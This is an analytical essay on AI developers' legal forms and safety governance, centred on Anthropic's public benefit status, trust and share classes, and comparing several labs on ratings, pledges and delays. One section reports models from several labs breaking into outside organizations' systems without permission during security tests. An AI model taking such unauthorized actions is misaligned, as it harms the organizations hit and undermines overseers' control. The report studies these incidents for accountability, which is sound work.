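A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The directors choose the goals and the standards for measuring progress. They needn't publish the report or have an outsider check it unless the company's certificate requires this. A developer could set a goal of publishing more safety research, report a rise from 40 papers to 60, and not mention that it had skipped a test. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring its benefit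 to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit is costly.

### Who can sue, and how a company can leave

Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they must together own 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

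Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, so a 2% stake would cost about $28 billion at the offering price of $83. Each of the seven co-founders covered by the company's special voting arrangement owns about 240 million shares, or 1.4%, so none of them could have met the 2% threshold for suing alone. Now that Anthropic is listed, anyone with about 24,100 shares can sue. That makes enforcement much easier, both for investors who think the company tests too little and for those who think it gives up too much profit. No reported Delaware decision appears to have held directors liable for balancing competing interests badly.

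A PBC can become an ordinary corporation fairly easily. Until 2020, holders of two-thirds of the stock had to approve the change. Now the board can propose it and holders of a simple majority of the voting stock can approve it, unless the company's certificate requires a larger vote. A charity leaving the charitable sector would have to pay fair value for its assets, but a PBC pays nothing to convert.

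Musk's company xAI shows that a company can drop its benefit status with little public notice. xAI was a benefit corporation under Nevada law, which differs in its details from Delaware's, until May 9, 2024, about two months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. It didn't announce the change, which became widely known only when CNBC reported it from Nevada records in August 2025. xAI now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in a public offering in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

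Other companies have instead adopted PBC status. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, set up Thinking Machines Lab as a PBC in 2025. The software company Veeva Systems, which went public in 2013 as an ordinary corporation, became a PBC in 2021. ABC News counts it among the few publicly traded PBCs, along with the insurer Lemonade and the eyewear company Warby Parker, all of them much smaller than Anthropic.

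### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This purpose is more specific about conduct than OpenAI's mission because it includes the word "responsibly", but Anthropic's directors only have to balance it against other interests.

Anthropic's main addition to the public benefit corporation form is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its 2023 paper *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* introduced the trust as an independent body of five financially disinterested people who would choose a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trust has the same purpose as the company, so trustees must also consider stockholders' interests. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

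The trust now acts through a single share of Class T stock, which can't earn any money. It uses that share to elect and remove most of the company's directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees and one empty seat:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
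- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, although Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, was among the first trustees in 2023. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be enough for choosing capable directors, but it would be a weakness if the trustees had to judge for themselves whether a test result was alarming.

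When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. But the filing for its stock offering states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release itself, while Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors they chose to do so, or replace them with directors who would.

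The trust lacked a working majority on the board for part of 2026. One of its four directors resigned in May, and it had not chosen a successor by October 7 (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three to release it, Amodei would have decided. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by filling the seat.

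The trust has a right to advance notice of some decisions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model, so the trust could try to use its directors to stop the transfer. The trustees would hear about a planned transfer from the company's managers, as the members of OpenAI's safety committee do.

### One share with 50.1% of the vote

Before the public offering, Anthropic's leaders had no special votes. They were preparing to give themselves some to protect against pressure from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes the result, a single share of Class F stock held by a company that seven of the co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and helps elect the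 directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | The founders' company, one share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
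| T | The trust, one share | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

Founder control is common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public had more than one class of stock, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites. Anthropic's version is unusual because the founders' votes don't depend on how much stock they keep. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of his or her shares, but neither giving away 98% nor selling new stock would reduce the founders' voting power.

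Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that the seven founders vote together, so any four of them can decide how to use the 50.1%. If most of them can't agree, the share follows the public's votes. For example, if one founder left and the other six split evenly over a merger, public investors would decide. The share ends once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so while three remained, two people could control the majority vote.

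Anthropic justifies the arrangement by describing the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but stockholders can't do anything if it stops being true. In its filing, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they generally can't affect any vote or election "regardless of how they vote". The company is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's listing rules, which exempts it from some requirements, such as having a majority of independent directors.

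### How the founders could overrule the trust

The trust's right to choose most of the board does not expire, but stockholders can change it. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent, because the design was an experiment that might need correcting. The certificate in force before the offering gave other stockholders no way to override the trust, so loops inferred that the method must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

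Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders would therefore need the employees' support to do so, so the employees' votes matter in a dispute over safety.

If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei because they believed he had hidden a dangerous test result, Anthropic's employees could join the founders and vote to weaken the trust. OpenAI's employees could only threaten to quit when their board did something similar in November 2023. Most Anthropic employees presumably own stock that would fall in value during such a fight, and they may know and trust the founders better than they know the trustees. But if the founders wanted to weaken the trust to speed up a release, they would also need the employees' consent, and some of those who had built and tested the model might be the first to object.

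This makes the founders' control weaker in some ways than the 50.1% suggests. They can't remove the directors the trust has chosen, and the board, which those directors dominate, would have to approve any plan to give up PBC status before the founders could supply the majority of votes. If the trust's directors and the founders agreed on the change, no public investor could stop it unless the certificate gives another class of stock a say.

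Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who could say no when commercial pressure conflicts with Anthropic's mission. The trust's directors formally have that power, but it is less clear whether they would keep it after using it against the founders.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell stock to the public must describe the risks to investors, which gives investors less reason to sue if those risks come true. Anthropic's filing has more than 90 pages of such warnings, including "existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Anthropic also warns that its governance may make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers.

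These warnings could help safety. If Anthropic holds back a profitable model next year, stockholders will find it hard to argue that they weren't told the company had other goals. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have been blunter. In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and makes clear that it won't slow AI development on its own. (A month after filing, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.) He also reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. A director who believes that has a strong reason to vote against any long delay, even if she cares only about the mission.

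Some investors worried about PBC status, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that it could lead them to discount the stock. The offering still raised more than SpaceX's, and the shares rose on their first day. There may have been a discount anyway, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic were an ordinary corporation. But the offering does show that a developer can raise a great deal of money without offering investors control.

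### Whether good intentions survive a buyout

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) explains how a company can become purely profit-seeking even if its owners don't want it to, which the paper calls "amoral drift".

Suppose a million people each own one share of a careful AI developer. The share is worth $100, and would be worth $120 if the company stopped testing its models for dangers to outsiders. Each owner would give up $30 to prevent that. In a vote, each owner chooses as if her vote decided the result, so they all vote to keep testing.

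Then a buyer who cares only about money offers $110 a share. Anyone who refuses will get $105 later, when the buyer forces out the remaining owners. Each owner therefore gains at least $5 by selling, whatever the others do. If her share has only a one in ten thousand chance of deciding the outcome, she values the expected harm from selling at about a third of a cent, so she sells. All the owners sell, and the buyer makes at least $10 a share by ending the testing, though the owners would have voted to keep it.

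A strict duty on directors to take the best price makes this worse, as Gadinis's Twitter example suggests. A PBC's directors don't have that duty, but that may not be enough, because a buyer with a majority of the votes could replace them.

Anthropic's special shares deal with that problem. A buyer who acquired every Class A and Class N share would own the whole financial value of the company but have only 49.9% of the general vote, and couldn't elect the trust's directors. To take control, the buyer would have to persuade people whose voting shares pay no dividends. Defenders of founder control and trusts can reasonably say that this blocks the buyout in Hart and Zingales's argument.

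But their own remedy was for companies to let shareholders vote on policy, so that investors with a conscience could act on it. Anthropic's structure prevents this as well. If 90% of its public investors wanted more safety testing, the founders could still outvote them.

Founders may also drift from their mission without selling the company. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus and gave its founders extra votes, which they have kept. Critics have since accused the company of abandoning the motto. The motto wasn't legally binding and was too vague for the example to prove much, but outside investors couldn't have forced the founders to change.

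Anthropic's founders have a large financial interest in its share price, even though the Class F share pays nothing. At $83 a share, each founder's Class A stock is worth about $20 billion. If a delay cut the price by a tenth, each would lose about $2 billion on paper, or $400 million counting only the fifth they haven't promised to give away. The trustees would lose nothing, which is the best argument for having both founders and trustees. Gadinis, writing separately in Fortune, thinks the company's mission still "needs machinery" (Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*).

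A company can also get another company's staff and technology without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a PBC that made a chatbot called Pi. Reuters reported that Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection kept its legal form and its mission, but most of the people who had worked on that mission now worked for Microsoft. Extra votes wouldn't have prevented this, since employees can leave without stockholders' approval.

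Competition can have the same effect on a company even if none of its people leave. Kreps wonders whether developers will rethink their models' guardrails as they compete with Chinese open-source models that answer almost any question. In that case the pressure would come from customers, and neither the founders nor the trust could remove it by voting.

### Which incentives the devices change

Of the four questions about a developer's incentives, Anthropic's devices deal most thoroughly with who can replace the decision-makers.

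| Device | Question it bears on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's balancing duty | None directly | Lets directors give up profit for the public benefit, without making them |
| Report every two years | None directly | Gives stockholders information that the company selects |
| Class T share | Who can replace the decision-makers? | The trust chooses most directors |
| Class F share | Who can replace the decision-makers? | The founders choose the rest, and investors can't dislodge them |
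| Class E stock | Who can replace the decision-makers? | Employees get a say in a few matters |
| Class N stock | Where does the next round of money come from? | Business partners can invest without getting votes |
| Public Benefit Fund and founders' pledges | Who receives the surplus? | Part of the stock's value goes to public purposes |

The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of Anthropic, worth roughly $70 billion at the offering price. Anthropic set up the fund, which can't vote. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, began with 26% of its company and chooses the company's whole board. The founders' pledges also change who eventually gets the money, but a founder who plans to spend it on a good cause may want growth as much as one who plans to keep it.

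None of the devices makes Anthropic pay for harm to people outside the company. Those people depend on liability law, as they would with any other developer.

Anthropic's need for money may matter more than its votes. By Mowshowitz's reading, it had $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. It raised another $79 billion before expenses by selling its own shares in the offering, calculated from the numbers that Anthropic (2026) announced. That leaves about $590 billion to come from customers, lenders or new investors, and its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. Revenue is growing fast, so the company may well cover the gap. The directors can postpone a release without losing their seats, but Amazon and Google, which sell Anthropic computing power as well as owning its stock, will still expect payment.

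## Whether legal form predicts how AI developers act on safety

Anthropic's directors can delay a model without losing their seats, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can order a delay. If these powers matter, the two companies should act more cautiously than developers without them. They can be compared with Google and Meta, which are ordinary corporations, and with the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit with no shareholders. Outsiders can observe some of what each of the five does, including whether it delays models, keeps its safety promises, reports accidents and lets others test its work.

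### What the ratings measure

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a widely reported comparison of AI companies, published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected public documents and survey answers about nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance, using 37 indicators that each expert weighted as they saw fit. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

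| Developer | Legal form | Overall score | Governance grade | Average of the other five grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.66 | B | 2.46 |
| OpenAI | PBC that a charity controls | 2.28 | C | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | 2.01 | C- | 2.00 |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | 1.32 | D+ | 1.00 |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX; a benefit corporation until May 2024 | 0.65 | F | 0.54 |

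The other four companies, three Chinese and one French, scored between 0.33 and 0.88. No company did better than a C+.

The two developers with unusual governance ranked first and second among the nine companies. A random ranking would produce that result one time in 36. But the Chinese and French companies differ from the American ones in much more than legal form, including the laws they work under and how much they publish. Among the five American-owned developers, a random ranking would put the same two first and second one time in ten.

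Developers with the same legal form also differ widely. Google DeepMind and Meta, neither of which has a trust or a charity above it, are 0.69 points apart, slightly more than the 0.65 points between Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

One of the four governance indicators is the company's legal structure, so a developer's score depends partly on its legal form. The last column of the table leaves out the governance grade and averages the other five letter grades. The order stays the same, but OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks from 0.27 points to 0.12, partly because letter grades are rounded. Even with the legal structure indicator included, OpenAI's governance grade was only one step above Google DeepMind's. The reviewers also considered how companies treat employees who report problems. The institute scored the quality of whistleblowing policies at 5.7 out of 10 for Anthropic, 5.6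 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI and 4.7 for Meta, an order that does not follow legal form.

The index may measure openness as much as safety. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the first five places, and answering was one of the index's indicators. xAI didn't answer this time and fell from fourth to seventh, although reviewers also found little sign of a real safety team there. The institute can't check what companies say about themselves, and it keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. The index uses evidence only up to June 3, 2026, before that summer's accidents.

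The Allen Institute isn't in the index, because the Future of Life Institute mainly chooses companies that have built the most capable models. The Allen Institute publishes its Olmo models along with their training data and code, so outsiders can examine them far more closely than ChatGPT or Claude. It can't recall a model once it's published, but its models are much weaker than the leading ones, so a mistake would probably do less harm. The institute's absence from the index suggests that the strongest effect of the charitable form may be to limit which models an organization can build. An organization that can't sell shares finds it hard to pay for the most powerful models, which is why OpenAI stopped being only a charity.

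### Promises that four developers weakened

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged to pause if their models approached certain dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four have since weakened or abandoned those pledges. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves less carefully. Google DeepMind in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its rules. One reviewer thought the retreat by Anthropic, the developer with the highest score, had undermined such frameworks "across the board".

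Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also dropped earlier bans on military uses of their models. Unlike the others, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use.

*Not For Private Gain* (2026) identifies further slippage in OpenAI's safety commitments. The Preparedness Framework commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches a critical capability level, but the narrower Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, doesn't. The older document also requires OpenAI to work with outside testers, while under the newer one it "may" seek their input. OpenAI had promised to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the critical level. In August it announced that it would revise the framework and slow some training in the meantime, but by September it had classified its Astra model at the critical level for hacking without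 having made the update.

Legal form seems to affect who can enforce a promise. OpenAI has its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and Anthropic has its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release over its executives' objections. They also noted that Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment. But OpenAI weakened its pledge despite the SSC's power.

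### Six weeks, or two to three days

Anthropic has twice held back work to its own disadvantage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the company had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. The delay came before Anthropic announced its trust, so the trust can't explain the decision.

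The second delay is larger and better documented. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models' capabilities to projects that included alignment. The models it already sells are unaffected. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the passage where Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also writes that no accident prompted it.

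Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated a much smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that their model gives a median delay in dangerous capabilities of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The estimated delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues, and the company can presumably use better methods when the training starts.

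Both descriptions could be accurate. The forecasters measure when dangerous capabilities arrive, while Amodei mainly wants time to protect the model's weights from theft and to train the model more carefully. If his staff find a serious weakness during those six weeks, the delay will have been worth more than two or three days. But the length of a delay is often a misleading measure of a developer's caution. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. If Anthropic keeps this up as AI takes over more of the research, the forecasters expect it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, several times the effect of the six-week delay.

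It isn't clear that Anthropic's investors minded the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the share price rose about 8% from the previous close, to $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement. That made each co-founder with 240 million shares about $1.8 billion richer on paper. We can't tell from one morning's trading what investors thought of the delay, since Amodei also published a plan for regulating the whole industry that day. Still, the rise is some evidence against the common assumption that shareholders always punish caution. If that assumption is wrong, measures that protect directors from shareholders may matter less than they seem to.

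The passage announcing the delay doesn't mention the trust. Amodei and the other founders could have made the same decision in an ordinary corporation, as long as they kept enough votes.

### How four companies reported their accidents

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered outside organizations' computer systems without permission during security tests. These accidents let us compare the developers on the same kind of failure at roughly the same time.

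OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026). On July 30 it disclosed three incidents. Its first search of about 141,000 test transcripts had missed some, so it later searched roughly 481 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, and reports that the company notified everyone affected. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported an incident from its own tests of a Claude model in August.

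Google's incident happened in May, but the public learned of it only in September. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) credits The Wall Street Journal with the first report and accuses Google of keeping quiet for months. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google was by then one of the few laboratories that hadn't disclosed a security lapse. Meta's models were also known by then to have entered another organization's systems.

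The PBCs' disclosures don't clearly show that they are more candid than Google. OpenAI disclosed its accident after the victim had gone public, and Anthropic looked for accidents of its own after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's fourth incident became public about eight months after it happened, twice as long as Google's took, though Anthropic apparently hadn't known about it. The clearest difference is that Anthropic searched a very large number of records when nobody had accused it of anything. That probably reflects how the company is run more than its legal form, since no rule for PBCs required the search.

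The accidents weren't limited to one legal form. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment that another company had built, and Google's accident also happened during an outside firm's tests. The SSC, a mission-only rule for directors and a trust with financially disinterested members didn't prevent the same basic mistake.

Both PBCs brought in outsiders after the accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, announced plans for an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR and another research group had published an investigation of OpenAI's attack a few days earlier. Before the accidents, none of the four had much independent scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company had an outside party review its safety evaluations, and that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid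 their testers. OpenAI also acknowledged that some outside testing was finished only after its own staff had been using a model widely.

### Why the comparison proves so little

Hospital researchers had thousands of organizations to compare and still disagreed about how much ownership matters. This comparison covers five AI developers, only one of which is a nonprofit without an affiliated company.

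Developers' legal forms have also changed while researchers were studying them. OpenAI has had three legal forms, and xAI gave up its benefit status in May 2024, six months before the first edition of the index, so nobody can compare its ratings before and after. Anthropic's founders gained their special share in October 2026, after the latest ratings. OpenAI's recapitalization was only seven months old at the evidence cutoff for those ratings, and companies take longer than that to change their habits.

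Founders choose their company's legal form, so it is hard to tell whether the form itself affects how they act on safety. People who worry about dangerous AI are more likely to set up a trust, and they would probably have tested their models carefully without one. Protection from investors lets founders be careful but doesn't give them a reason to be. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes, is about as safe from a shareholder revolt as Anthropic's founders are, but Meta's score is half of Anthropic's.

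If legal forms were assigned at random, a careful founder might end up running an ordinary corporation. If that company still delayed releasing its models, the founder would be the cause. Researchers can't assign legal forms at random, but they could study what happens when a founder leaves, since a trust or a charity should matter most when the people who chose it are gone. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet lost its chief executive for more than a few days.

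### Other explanations

Competition explains the weakened pledges better than legal form does, because all four companies weakened theirs despite having different forms. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Several companies had already called for a way to pause together, but according to the Future of Life Institute none had promised to pause first. Anthropic's six-week delay was therefore a small exception to what its written policy suggested.

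Competition can also spread good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says those companies often then become interested in the same practice. In September, Anthropic committed to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI named four organizations that would do similar work. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, as Amodei's account would suggest, but it also needed to restore trust after the attack on Hugging Face, and the White House was encouraging such arrangements.

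Computing costs affect all the leading developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors, lenders and suppliers, while Google and Meta can pay for much of their computing from advertising profits. If money were the main obstacle to caution, Google and Meta should find it easiest to delay a model. They don't appear to be more cautious, so the need for money can't fully explain how cautious developers are.

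Government action has stopped a model's release faster than any company's board is known to have done. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The department later restricted an OpenAI model. Government rules also help explain AI developers' written safety frameworks. Despite their different legal forms, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated theirs as American and European deadlines approached.

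Employees may be the hardest influence to measure. More than a thousand signed the July statement, and Anthropic mentioned their letter in Fortune (2026) when it discussed slowing down. Employees in every kind of company can pressure their managers, and researchers who are expensive to replace can do so more effectively than most. But employees don't always push for caution, as those who threatened to leave OpenAI in 2023 showed.

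### What a test aimed at safety would measure

Charity law tests measure prices, customers, publications, ownership and control. A safety test would need to measure what a developer gives up for safety. It would cover whether someone outside management learned about a danger in time, whether that person could stop the work, and what the developer lost by stopping. Like Colombo's test for hospitals, it would also have to compare a developer with its competitors.

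Three published proposals measure parts of this. They apply to different developers and could be used together.

*Not For Private Gain* asks OpenAI for a report that would test whether a duty in a company's charter works in practice. The report would describe when the SSC used its powers, include the contract language that defines a safety decision, and give figures on the committee's money and staff that readers can compare from year to year. It would also explain how OpenAI would carry out its charter's promise to help a careful rival. None of this needs a new law, because OpenAI already has to publish an annual report on its mission. But the company would write the report itself and could choose flattering numbers. For example, reporting that the SSC met forty times would be misleading if it heard about no accidents in those meetings.

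A measure of how developers use their computing power would be harder to manipulate. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In the paper's example, a company spends 64% on improving capabilities, 19% on serving customers and 4% on research that doesn't improve capabilities, including safety. It then cuts the capabilities share to 19% and uses more than half of its computing power to serve customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year.

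Their measure would also help courts decide whether an activity is a "substantial part" of a charity's work, a term the regulations don't define. In an AI laboratory, computing power would often be the most informative thing to count. A laboratory that called itself a safety charity but used only 4% of its computing power for safety research would find it hard to show that safety was its main activity. It could still try to reclassify its work. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes the model both safer and easier to sell, so an auditor would have to decide whether to count the research as safety or commercial work.

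The disclosure scheme also helps a company that needs money, because moving computing power from research to customers brings in revenue immediately. A developer that spends less on its next model can earn more from the current one, at least until a competitor overtakes it.

Amodei's own plan would regulate every frontier developer, whatever its legal form. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside each company. The government could block releases and dangerous internal work. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies also couldn't use a new model that was much more capable than its predecessors to help improve later ones.

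These rules would cover internal tests like the ones that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Lifland supports most of the plan but expects even the longer waiting period to delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. He also thinks disputes over what counts as an unacceptable risk are inevitable because the science of risk assessment is immature.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who wrote an earlier version of the plan as well as to its contents. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and he doesn't want the industry to police itself. That is a good reason for Congress, not Amodei, to write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that developers need "predictable, verifiable pacing", not occasional decisions to slow down. Anthropic's voluntary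 delay doesn't meet that standard, because the company could end it without explaining why.

OpenAI's suggestion of a common limit on capabilities shows how easily developers could evade a badly chosen measure. The limit would rely partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limit would help, but less than other limits would. They note that someone could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would have high perplexity on ordinary text, so it would look weaker than it was.

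### The case for leaving charity law out of it

Only one of the nine companies in the index, OpenAI, is controlled by a charity. A safety test in tax law would therefore apply to OpenAI's parent and a few small nonprofits such as the Allen Institute, but not to the other eight companies.

The test might also drive away the developers it was meant for. A charity that faced a strict safety test could respond by giving up control of its company, as OpenAI proposed in December 2024 before dropping the plan in May 2025. New founders would choose a public benefit corporation from the start. If the test applied only to charities, careless founders could avoid it, and only cautious ones would have to prove their caution.

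The IRS would be a poor judge of AI safety because it would need experts on AI, and its main penalty, ending a tax exemption, wouldn't stop a release. A specialist agency could test a model before release and order changes regardless of the developer's tax status.

Charity law has the advantage of already being in force. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used it to get their safety conditions in 2025, while general rules were still incomplete. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which reports on the index, describes voluntary commitments eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable. Until legislators act, it would be a mistake to stop using charity law because it applies to only one company, especially when that company is one of the largest.

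General rules could also set minimum requirements for every developer, while charity law holds charities to any promises that go further. OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a careful rival is the best example. No legislature is likely to require that of every company, but OpenAI promised it voluntarily when it was still a charity seeking the public's trust.
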